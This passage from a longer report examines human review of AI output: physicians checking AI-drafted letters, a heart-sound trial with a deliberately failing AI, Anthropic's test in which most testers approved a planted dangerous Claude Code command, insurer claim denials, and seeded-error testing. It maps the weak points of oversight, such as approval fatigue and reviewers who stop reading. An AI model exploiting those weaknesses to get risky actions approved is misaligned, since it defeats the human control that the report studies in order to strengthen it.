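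Wickens and colleagues' criticism of the awareness measure is also convincing. The crews rated how important the plant readings were but did not report the readings themselves. A physician could know that kidney function matters for a dose without knowing the patient's test result. Wickens and colleagues add that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the crews reported feeling less involved as automation increased.

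Two other features made complacency unlikely. Every scenario included a valve that failed to close, so the failure would hardly have surprised crews after the first scenario. Crews also had no competing task, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to doing several tasks at once.

Given these objections, the nuclear study doesn't refute the lumberjack effect. But Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the effect holds for experienced professionals is still an open question.

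In a later exchange, Skraaning and Jamieson argued that automation failures in laboratory experiments are rarely like real ones. An experimenter typically makes the automation stop working for no apparent reason. In a real plant or aircraft, a badly configured sensor may feed false data to automation that otherwise works as designed. They cited a review of experiments on automated driving in which only two studies used failures of this more complex kind.

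Skraaning and Jamieson also quote a colleague's observation that failures in experiments usually occur at random, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In aviation and defence, operators learn which situations it fails in. Physicians may likewise learn that an AI system handles appointments well and doses badly, and check accordingly. A model based on random failures would then predict too little checking of doses, and might predict too much checking of other kinds of draft that have not yet been wrong.

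### Reading documents one at a time

In the cockpit and robotic-arm tests, people watched several displays while events continued without them. A physician reviewing drafts handles one at a time, and each stays on the screen until the physician decides. An analyst would have to redefine most of SEEV's terms to apply it to this work.

Expectancy needs the biggest change. In a cockpit, it depends on how often a display changes. Every new draft comes with a different patient's record, so under that definition SEEV would predict that physicians keep looking at the record, however reliable the AI system is. Expectancy should instead depend on how often the record contradicts the draft, which may be once in a hundred drafts.

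Effort depends mostly on reading time and little on the distance between displays. Moving the eyes to another instrument takes a fraction of a second, but reading the source passage in the 81-second example took 45 seconds. Salience hardly helps the physician find the error, because "20 milligrams" looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so the physician can find it only by comparing the draft with the record.

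The 7.5-second limit has no direct equivalent when a physician reviews a draft. A pilot has limited time to notice an aircraft on the runway, but a physician decides when to approve the draft. NSEEV would have to predict when a reviewer stops reading, which it wasn't designed to do.

Wickens's distinction between eyes and mind probably also matters more for documents. Anyone paying attention can see an arm heading for a table, but a physician can read every line of a record without realising that a dose is too high for a patient with failing kidneys. Suppose a model correctly predicts that physicians will open the record for 60% of drafts, and they catch 80% of the errors when they do. If the errors can't be found any other way, physicians catch 48% of them overall. SEEV could at best predict the 60%, so the hospital would have to measure the 80%.

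SEEV could be more useful if the analyst let expectancy depend on experience instead of setting it by hand. Under the learning rule from the break-even calculation, a physician who starts with no idea of the error rate would expect an error in 1 draft in 10 after 8 sound drafts, and in 1 in 100 after 98. With these values, SEEV could predict how quickly physicians will stop opening records, without a separate penalty for complacency. The analyst would still have to estimate how much weight physicians give to effort and value, and then test the predictions on physicians whose data were not used in those estimates.

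## What people catch when they review current AI systems

In a trial with an AI system that gradually failed, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) measured whether physicians who opened the patient's record also caught the error (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*).

### Heart sounds and a failing AI system

Forty-eight participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

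The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, and 11 were experienced doctors. Experience made no difference to the results.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants could be right only by rejecting its recommendation, which means they caught 58% of its errors. Half of the recordings were abnormal, and tossing a coin would have caught 50% of the errors.

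Lack of time doesn't explain this, since participants could replay each recording as often as they liked. Skipping the check doesn't explain it either, at least for half of them. Schlicker and colleagues had these 24 participants classify each sound before seeing the recommendation and then let them revise their answer, a technique called cognitive forcing that is meant to make people think for themselves. The accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, which also counts against tiredness. But in the last three blocks, participants' final answers were less accurate than unassisted ones. They had listened and often reached the right answer but then abandoned it, which is automation bias in the strict sense.

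Cognitive forcing didn't help. In the last block, participants who answered first caught 52% of the wrong recommendations, and those who saw the recommendation first caught 65%. With 24 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of that size, so the result doesn't show that answering first does harm, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

Deferring to the AI was fairly sensible in any single case, given what the researchers had said about its accuracy. Suppose a physician working alone is right on 80% of recordings, believes the AI is right on 96%, and assumes their mistakes are independent. The physician should expect to disagree with the AI on about 22% of recordings, and the AI should be right in 86% of those disagreements. But in the last block, the same physician would disagree with the AI on eight recordings in ten. If the AI really were 96% accurate, that many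 disagreements would occur in only about one in 5,000 runs of ten recordings.

Few participants seem to have noticed the run. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. In the last block, average trust was still 3.03 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. Participants in the group that answered first became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

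In the first block, participants made the opposite mistake: they rejected correct recommendations. The AI was right 90% of the time, but participants were right only 81% of the time. They gave 89 wrong answers in 480 cases, while the AI gave 48. Even if they followed all 48 wrong recommendations, they must have rejected at least 41 of the 432 correct ones, or nearly one in ten.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. Participants working with the AI did no better than the AI alone in the first block, and did worse than a person alone in the other three.

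A real AI system's accuracy is unlikely to fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and physicians normally know more about a patient than age group, sex and recording position on the chest. Ten recordings with a good system are also too few to create the trust that builds up over months. The trial is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about complacency. For deciding how much AI output physicians can check, it shows that they can approve nearly half of the wrong outputs even with unlimited time.

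### Dangerous commands in a coding session

The catch rate was far lower in a test of people supervising a coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment where the agent, Claude Code, regularly asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

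Only 143 of the 1,053 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is what we would expect if people learn from a run of harmless requests. Under the learning rule from the break-even calculation, the chance that the next request is dangerous is 1 in 52 after 50 harmless ones. But a vigilance decrement would produce the same decline, because people who have seen more requests have usually also worked longer. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve everything immediately probably get through more requests in a session, so they could be over-represented among those who had already seen 50.

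Whatever caused the decline, it accounts for only a small part of the failure. Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, before they could have learned to stop reading from a long run of safe requests in that session. They may have already picked up the habit from other software. Some may not have recognised the danger, although Anthropic considered it obvious. Others may have understood the command and approved it because the project wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic could have shown the same commands to a separate group and asked whether each was dangerous. If most had said yes, failure to recognise the danger would be a poor explanation for the misses.

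Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automated check that replaces these approvals, so it had a reason to want human review to look weak. The sample is large enough that chance would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The main doubt is whether the result applies to developers working on their own files, who would probably be more careful because a deleted project would be their own loss.

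A command is also much shorter than most code. Someone reviewing several hundred lines an agent wrote has to work out what they do together, which takes longer and leaves more places where the reviewer could miss an error. The 13.6% figure isn't a sound estimate for reviewing code of that length.

### How supervision changes with experience

The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is consistent with users catching anywhere from none to all of the dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 30, they could be rejecting the dangerous one and 29 harmless ones, or 30 harmless ones.

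Data on user experience are more revealing because they include people who stop approving actions altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions chose to let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users still supervised the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

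Not every interruption is a caught error. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to go on alone. An interruption can also come too late, since the agent's actions take effect before anyone has approved them. This matters little when an action is easy to undo, and Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions on its public API to be irreversible.

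The figures compare newer users with more experienced ones, so they may partly reflect who keeps using the agent. Someone who distrusts it is unlikely to reach 750 sessions. Users may also be right to intervene less if the agent has improved, so a drop in interventions doesn't by itself show complacency. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

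People also supervise less closely when the work is harder. On the programming interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic first suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That would reflect a limit on how much people can check more than misplaced trust. Anthropic adds that complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom anyway.

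### AI-drafted messages to patients

Physicians who answer patients' messages have done far more gated review of AI drafts than the participants in any experiment, but most of the evidence concerns time and editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts, which were generally longer than what clinicians wrote themselves. Many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden, though measured time savings were inconsistent. A hospital that sets its review load by asking physicians how busy they feel could therefore set it too high.

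Low use also makes the editing figures hard to interpret. A physician who ignores a poor draft and starts from a blank page can't miss an error in it. Physicians edit the drafts that looked good enough to keep, and these may include the most convincing mistakes.

An edit shows that a physician read at least part of a draft, but not that they checked it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024) includes a 103-word draft to a patient with knee and elbow pain. The draft mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy, explained where test results would appear, and invited the patient to book another appointment. The physician cut this wordy draft to 59 words before sending it. That takes attention, but mainly to style and relevance. The physician could have done it without opening the patient's record to see whether any results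 had arrived.

The time clinicians spend on each message varies widely between hospitals. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a study at New York University in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 seconds is 7%, a reply took nearly five minutes without a draft and about four and a half with one. A clinician using drafts could therefore answer 13 or 14 messages an hour, compared with 23 at the pace measured in Groningen. The two hospitals may have started and stopped timing at different points, which is another reason for a hospital to time its own reviewers.

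The researchers in New York warned that reviewing and editing might cancel out the time saved. In a larger analysis of more than 146,000 primary-care conversations, a team led by Dartmouth researchers similarly concluded that drafts may not consistently reduce clinicians' work and can add editing, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. One of the researchers, Sarah Preum, said that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." If so, drafts will contain some errors that the wording gives no reason to suspect, and even an attentive physician will have trouble finding them by reading only the draft.

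None of these figures is a catch rate, which researchers can measure only by planting errors in drafts or having someone independently check what physicians sent. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues on AI in primary-care messaging as further evidence against assuming that physicians reliably correct wrong output.

### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed claim denials too quickly to have read the claims. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used software to compare the diagnosis on certain claims with a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for that diagnosis. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average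 of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 238 words a minute, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and a doctor who had worked there said the pace was 50 denials in ten seconds. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months.

All the denials together took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At 81 seconds each, as in the earlier example, they would have taken 6,750 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 20 doctors. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that having doctors review each claim would mean hiring many more of them. The doctors had so little time only because Cigna had designed the process not to require more. A model of attention would have had nothing to predict, because the doctors hadn't gradually become complacent about a check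 they used to carry out.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. In a later statement, The Cigna Group described the system as simple sorting technology that matches codes and involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence. It added that most patients pay nothing extra after such a denial, and that the process largely follows the one used by the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. ProPublica had reported, however, that Medicare's system automatically rejects wrongly coded claims but not those deemed medically unnecessary.

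The quality of the review depends little on whether the software counts as AI. Cigna's better argument is that a doctor who opens the file adds nothing if the rule is right, but in that case the doctor's signature adds nothing either. The rule was also sometimes wrong. Cigna used it to deny payment for a $350 vitamin D test for a patient named Nick van Terheyden, whose result had confirmed a deficiency. Cigna upheld the denial when he appealed. It paid seven months after the blood test, once an outside doctor had read the medical record and found the test justified.

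Cases like that were unlikely to teach Cigna's doctors much, because the company expected only 5% of people to appeal. ProPublica later reported figures from the chair of a congressional committee, who noted that members of Cigna's Medicare plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. This suggests that the number of complaints would be a poor measure of how many denials were wrong. The 80% is not the error rate of the automated denials, because the Medicare refusals were different decisions and people mostly appeal when they have a strong case.

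### Good drafts and harsh grades

Review of AI output can go well. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes a trial in which cardiologists checked draft reports on heart ultrasounds, some written by an AI system and some by people. The AI reports were noninferior, meaning they were not worse than the human ones by more than a margin set in advance. The cardiologists couldn't tell which drafts came from the AI, and AI assistance made the reports more consistent.

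This result is good for patients and for the cardiologists' workload, but it is weaker evidence of how well they check. A sound draft leads to a sound report even if the reviewer merely signs it, so the result would support a higher review load only if the cardiologists had also caught the drafts that were wrong. The halved reading time is ambiguous too. Reviewers could have finished sooner because clear, accurate drafts take less time to confirm, or because they stopped comparing the drafts with the scans.

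The cardiologists couldn't identify the AI drafts, so they couldn't treat them differently. A grading experiment suggests that people do treat AI output differently when they can identify it. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes a study by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in which education experts graded student work with the help of recommended grades. The researchers told some experts that the recommendations came from an AI and others that they came from a human grader. Both groups saw the same work and recommendations.

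Experts who thought they were supervising an AI intervened more when the recommendation seemed too harsh. Parker reports that the resulting "equity gap" was 22% larger than among those who thought they were supervising a person. Only the label differed, so a lack of time or an inability to see the problem can't explain the difference. These experts deferred less to a machine than to a colleague, unlike the heart-sound participants, who deferred to an AI they believed was 96% accurate.

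A reviewer can more easily claim to know better than the AI when grading than when classifying heart sounds. Grading is partly a matter of judgement, and an experienced teacher has good reason to trust their own, whereas a heart sound is either normal or abnormal, and a physician may well suspect that the AI detects things they can't hear. This may explain why the results differ, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Either way, a simulation that gives every reviewer the same tendency to accept AI advice will be wrong for some kinds of work.

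### The missing measurement

To decide how many reviewers it needs, an organisation has to know how the catch rate changes as more items arrive each hour. None of these studies varied the hourly number of items. The heart-sound trial set no pace. Anthropic's experiment comes closest, but it counted how many requests a tester had already seen, which doesn't distinguish 50 requests in half an hour from 50 in a day. The Cigna documents give a pace but no catch rate, and they have no slower group for comparison.

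Schlicker and colleagues cite research by Rieger and Manzey (2022) on time pressure among people using automated decision aids, and expect such pressure to make overseeing an AI even harder. A hospital would also need to know when reviewers' performance starts to decline, and how steeply, for its own kind of output.

Data on volume alone is easier to find. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams that monitor computer networks received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. The teams were plainly saturated, but the figures don't include how many real attacks they missed among the alerts they examined.

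Conklin and colleagues propose measuring the catch rate per unit of reviewer capacity, along with the miss rate and the time to a decision. They have no human data yet. A hospital that used only the first measure could be misled. Suppose 5% of drafts are faulty, and a physician catches 80% of the errors at 40 drafts an hour but only 50% at 80 an hour. Doubling the load raises the number of errors caught per hour from 1.6 to 2, so the physician appears more productive, but the number of errors that reach patients rises from 0.4 an hour to 2.

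## Setting a review limit and checking that it holds

A hospital that wants to limit how many AI drafts its physicians approve in an hour can use models to choose a reasonable starting pace. It will then have to measure what share of errors its own physicians catch at that pace, because the models can't establish this.

### Calculating a starting limit

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, recommends setting each reviewer's maximum load separately for each level of risk. It leaves the number to the organisation, which could work it out like this:

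| Step | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the time for reading, clicking and repairs | 81 seconds per draft | Reading speeds and tests of keystroke-level models |
| Add thinking time | 40 seconds, for eight claims at 5 seconds each | The hospital's own timings |
| Convert the total into a maximum rate | 121 seconds, or 29 drafts an hour | Arithmetic |
| Keep reviewers busy no more than 70% of the time | About 20 drafts an hour | Inference from studies of aircraft and missile control |
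| Measure the catch rate at that pace | Seeded errors | Direct measurement |

Without the thinking time, the limit would be 31 an hour instead of 20. The 70% ceiling is the least certain figure. If it is too low, the hospital pays for some idle time, and if it is too high, the problem should show up in the measured catch rate.

### Checking review times

Suppose a physician takes 10 seconds to approve a 120-word draft with 180 words of source text. Deciding and clicking take about 3 seconds, which leaves 7 seconds to read 300 words. That would require reading more than 2,500 words a minute, so the physician almost certainly didn't read everything.

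A hospital could set its threshold generously by assuming that physicians read 400 words a minute and take no time to think. Reading both texts and approving the draft would then take 48 seconds, and approvals much faster than that deserve a closer look. The threshold has to scale with the length of the text. The hospital should count the reviews that fall below it instead of looking at the average, because a physician who approves half the drafts in 3 seconds and leaves the other half open for 239 seconds will average exactly 121 seconds.

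Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for changes over time. Two warning signs are reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, but this is their own idea and is still untested.

A short review can still be careful. A physician who has treated a patient for years may need only one line of the record to check a dose. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, followed airport baggage screeners for four months. The screeners inspected bags faster as a session went on, whatever the load, but got worse at detecting test images only when the load was high. The English mammogram specialists also sped up without missing significantly more cancers.

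Long reviews are even harder to interpret than short ones, because they are poor evidence that someone read the draft. If a physician opens a draft, takes a phone call and then approves it unread, the log shows a five-minute review that looks careful. Recording when people scroll or open the patient's record would expose some of these cases. But most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues had opened every reading they needed. A very short review is still fairly good evidence that someone didn't read the draft.

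### Fake threats in airport baggage

For decades, airports have measured screeners' catch rates with threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to its picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system tells them immediately whether it was a projected one. European rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few projected threats.

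In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who detected more of the projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so the technique measures something useful. But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. A hospital should likewise expect seeded errors to make its reviewers look somewhat better than they are.

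It is less clear whether fake threats improve detection. The detection rate at this airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had just become familiar with the images. The study also had no comparison group that worked without fake threats.

Laboratory evidence is more encouraging. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. They found more of these Ts when 50 trials with feedback that always contained a T were added to 250 ordinary ones. False alarms did not rise significantly. In later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the added targets matched the real ones. It seems to have come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback alone.

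If the same is true of AI drafts, planting wrong doses will help physicians notice wrong doses but may do little to help them notice invented allergies. The experiment also added a target to one trial in six, a far higher share than the 2.9% of bags at the airport. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people check each scan. For now, a hospital has better reasons to plant errors to measure how well physicians catch them than to improve how well they do it.

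Researchers have also used projected threats to study how the catch rate changes with pace, which the studies of AI review did not do. In research by Meuter and Lacherez (2016) that Buser and colleagues summarise, screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94% of projected threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At a slower pace, the detection rate stayed stable. The four-month study found the same pattern in sessions of up to an hour. Reading letters is different work, so the threshold of 5.4 a minute doesn't carry over, but the same method can be used to measure how pace affects the catch rate for letters.

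### How many seeded errors are enough

If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a catch rate near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1², or about 62. If a team catches 50 of 62, its true catch rate is probably between 71% and 91%. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples *n* to about 246.

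If one draft in 50 contains a seeded error, the hospital needs 3,100 drafts to include 62 seeded errors. At 20 drafts an hour, that is 155 hours of reviewing, or about 19 hours each for a team of eight. The formula treats each seeded error as an independent test, so the hospital will need more than 62 if a few reviewers account for most of the misses. It will also need a separate set of seeded errors for each kind of error it cares about.

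The hospital needs more seeded errors to detect a small difference in catch rate between two workloads than a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 50%, it needs about 36 seeded errors at each workload. For a fall from 80% to 70%, it needs about 290 at each. A hospital can therefore find out fairly quickly that a limit is badly wrong, but fine-tuning the limit will take months.

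Scoring individual reviewers is harder still. Buser and colleagues calculated how many projected threats each screener had to see before differences in their scores mostly reflected real differences in performance. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough grouping, took an average of 125 threats. If a low score has consequences for the person, experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 threats, and ideally above 0.9, which took 481. If one draft in 50 contains a seeded error and a reviewer checks 20 drafts an hour, seeing 214 seeded errors would take 535 hours, or more than 13 weeks of full-time reviewing. Few physicians will ever review that much, so a hospital should measure the team's performance instead.

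Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seeded error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak grounds for any of these, because a reviewer who catches 80% of seeded errors still misses one in five.

### Recognisable errors and gaming

Seeded errors are useful only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with projected threats. About 34% looked wrong in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object. Others showed a gun in an implausible place, such as on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons.

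A draft that recommends 5,000 milligrams of a drug normally given in doses of 20 milligrams would be an unconvincing seeded error. More convincing ones could come from the AI system's own past mistakes, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying. But the hospital knows about most of those mistakes because somebody noticed them, so they are probably easier to catch than the ones nobody has found.

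The software must also stop a seeded error from taking effect when a physician approves it. It then has to send the correct draft for review, as airports do when they show screeners the same bag again without the projected threat. With one seeded error in 50 drafts, the extra review adds about 2% to the workload.

Reviewers can raise their score without checking better, for instance by warning each other about a test draft or by rejecting anything slightly doubtful. Someone who rejects every draft has a catch rate of 100%, so the hospital also has to count wrong rejections, which the airport data did not allow Buser and colleagues to do. The hospital also has to be careful how it reports misses, because Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer.

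Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge people's performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people are rewarded for meeting it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A hospital could reduce these problems by telling staff that it plants errors, reporting only team results and keeping those results out of appraisals, although this suggestion is untested and rests on a judgement about how people respond to being measured.

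Independent checks of approved drafts look for real errors, so they avoid the problem of realism. But measuring the catch rate this way takes many rechecks. If 2% of drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, a second physician who rechecked 1,000 approved drafts and missed nothing would find only about four faulty ones. A hospital could still recheck a small number, as a counterpart to the airport's covert tests.

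### When the catch rate is too low

Suppose reviewers catch only half of the seeded errors at 20 drafts an hour. The hospital can cut the rate to 10 and measure again. If the catch rate rises to 80%, the original limit was too high. If it stays at 50%, hiring more reviewers probably won't help, because the current reviewers didn't catch more of the errors when they had more time.

Reviewers who miss errors may have become complacent, or they may not recognise the errors even when they look. To find out which, the hospital can give the same kinds of draft to reviewers who have plenty of time and have been asked to look for mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar comparison between unhurried review and review at the normal workload. If the unhurried reviewers catch nearly all the errors, the original reviewers could have found them but weren't looking closely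 enough. If the unhurried reviewers miss just as many, the hospital needs better-qualified reviewers or a clearer source to check against.

This diagnosis is an inference from the research on workload and complacency. People who know they are being tested try harder, so the comparison may exaggerate complacency.

### Reviewing everything or reviewing less

If a hospital can't afford enough reviewers to check every draft properly, it may do better to have them check fewer. Take an AI system that produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which 20 contain an error. Checking 300 of them at 121 seconds each takes about ten hours. Spreading those ten hours over all 1,000 leaves 36 seconds for each, which is enough to read a 120-word draft and approve it, but not to read the source. Suppose that cuts the catch rate from 80% to 30%:

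| Policy | Review time | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000, catching 30% of errors | 10 hours | 6 | 14 |
| Review a random 300, catching 80% | 10 hours | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| Review the 300 that hold 70% of the errors, catching 80% | 10 hours | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Review all 1,000, catching 80% | 34 hours | 16 | 4 |

Reviewing a random sample does slightly worse than hurried review of everything, because 14 of the 20 errors are in outputs that nobody sees. A random sample is mainly useful for measuring how often the AI system makes errors. Choosing the 300 outputs well catches many more errors. Full review would need a catch rate of 56% to match that, which may not be possible at 36 seconds per output.

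The targeted policy requires the hospital to predict where the errors are, but not very accurately. It beats hurried full review as long as the chosen 300 letters contain more than 37.5% of the errors. But a new version of the AI system could start making mistakes in letters that used to be safe. To detect this, the hospital could check 50 of the other 700 letters each day, which takes about 1.7 hours. Over 20 working days, reviewers will find about seven errors in this sample if the selection works as planned, and about 16 if it is no better than chance.

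The example also assumes that reviewers still catch 80% of errors in the chosen pile. That seems reasonable, because nearly 5% of those outputs contain an error, compared with 2% overall, and people find errors more easily when errors are more common.

Its most questionable assumption is that all errors are equally harmful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for actions that are irreversible or unusual or that have serious consequences. Reviewing the outputs that could do the most harm may protect patients better than reviewing those most likely to contain errors, even if it catches fewer errors.

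The 700 outputs that nobody reviews are no longer under gated review. If the law or the hospital's own rules require a physician to approve every output, the hospital has to pay for the 34 hours or generate fewer drafts.

### Fewer approval requests

Software companies are already moving away from asking people to approve every action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a central weakness of approval prompts. Amazon's agent platform can hand an action back to the user, who can change its details or add information before it runs.

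In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated sending a reviewer fewer requests. The simulation used 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. In one version, the simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent every action for approval, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the 64% that looked riskiest.

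Turan points out that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue. It shows that asking for fewer approvals can be safer if people tire in this way, but it doesn't show that they do, and nobody can use the simulation to determine the right number of requests.

Mitchell and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the number of approval requests. An organisation can specify in advance what an agent may do without approval, or have the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Presenting them together lets the developer see how the changes fit, but each approval then covers more text. If the developer approves ten changes as quickly as they used to approve one, combining them has made the review worse.

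### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend compulsory breaks, like those in airport screening. The evidence that these improve detection is weak. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* compared screeners who took ten-minute breaks during an hour-long simulated task with screeners who took none. Neither group's performance declined. Breaks did reduce distress, which is a good reason to offer them. Given the four-month airport study's findings on load, slowing the queue may protect detection better than adding breaks without changing the pace.

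Rotation could mean changing tasks, or alternating between work with and without AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly suggests reserving some decisions for people, so that they keep the skills to judge the AI's work. Neither source tests this on people who review AI output. However, doing some work without AI might take little extra time. In Groningen, physicians who started from a blank reply took only 4 seconds longer in total than those who used much of the AI draft, so answering one message in ten without a draft would hardly reduce their capacity.

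### Changes to the review screen

Some of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would slow reviewers down. One is to have them record their own answer before seeing the AI's, which didn't help in the heart-sound trial. Another is to ask them a question such as "What evidence would change your mind?" when the stakes are high. If these questions appear too often, reviewers could start clicking through them without thinking. The proposals come from a position paper with no new experiments.

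Other changes make checking easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the record of an agent's actions. People found the usual records cumbersome to check, and a redesigned interface reduced the time they needed. A shorter review justifies a higher limit only if people still catch as many errors. A hospital that introduces a new screen should repeat the seeded-error test before it raises its limit on drafts per hour.
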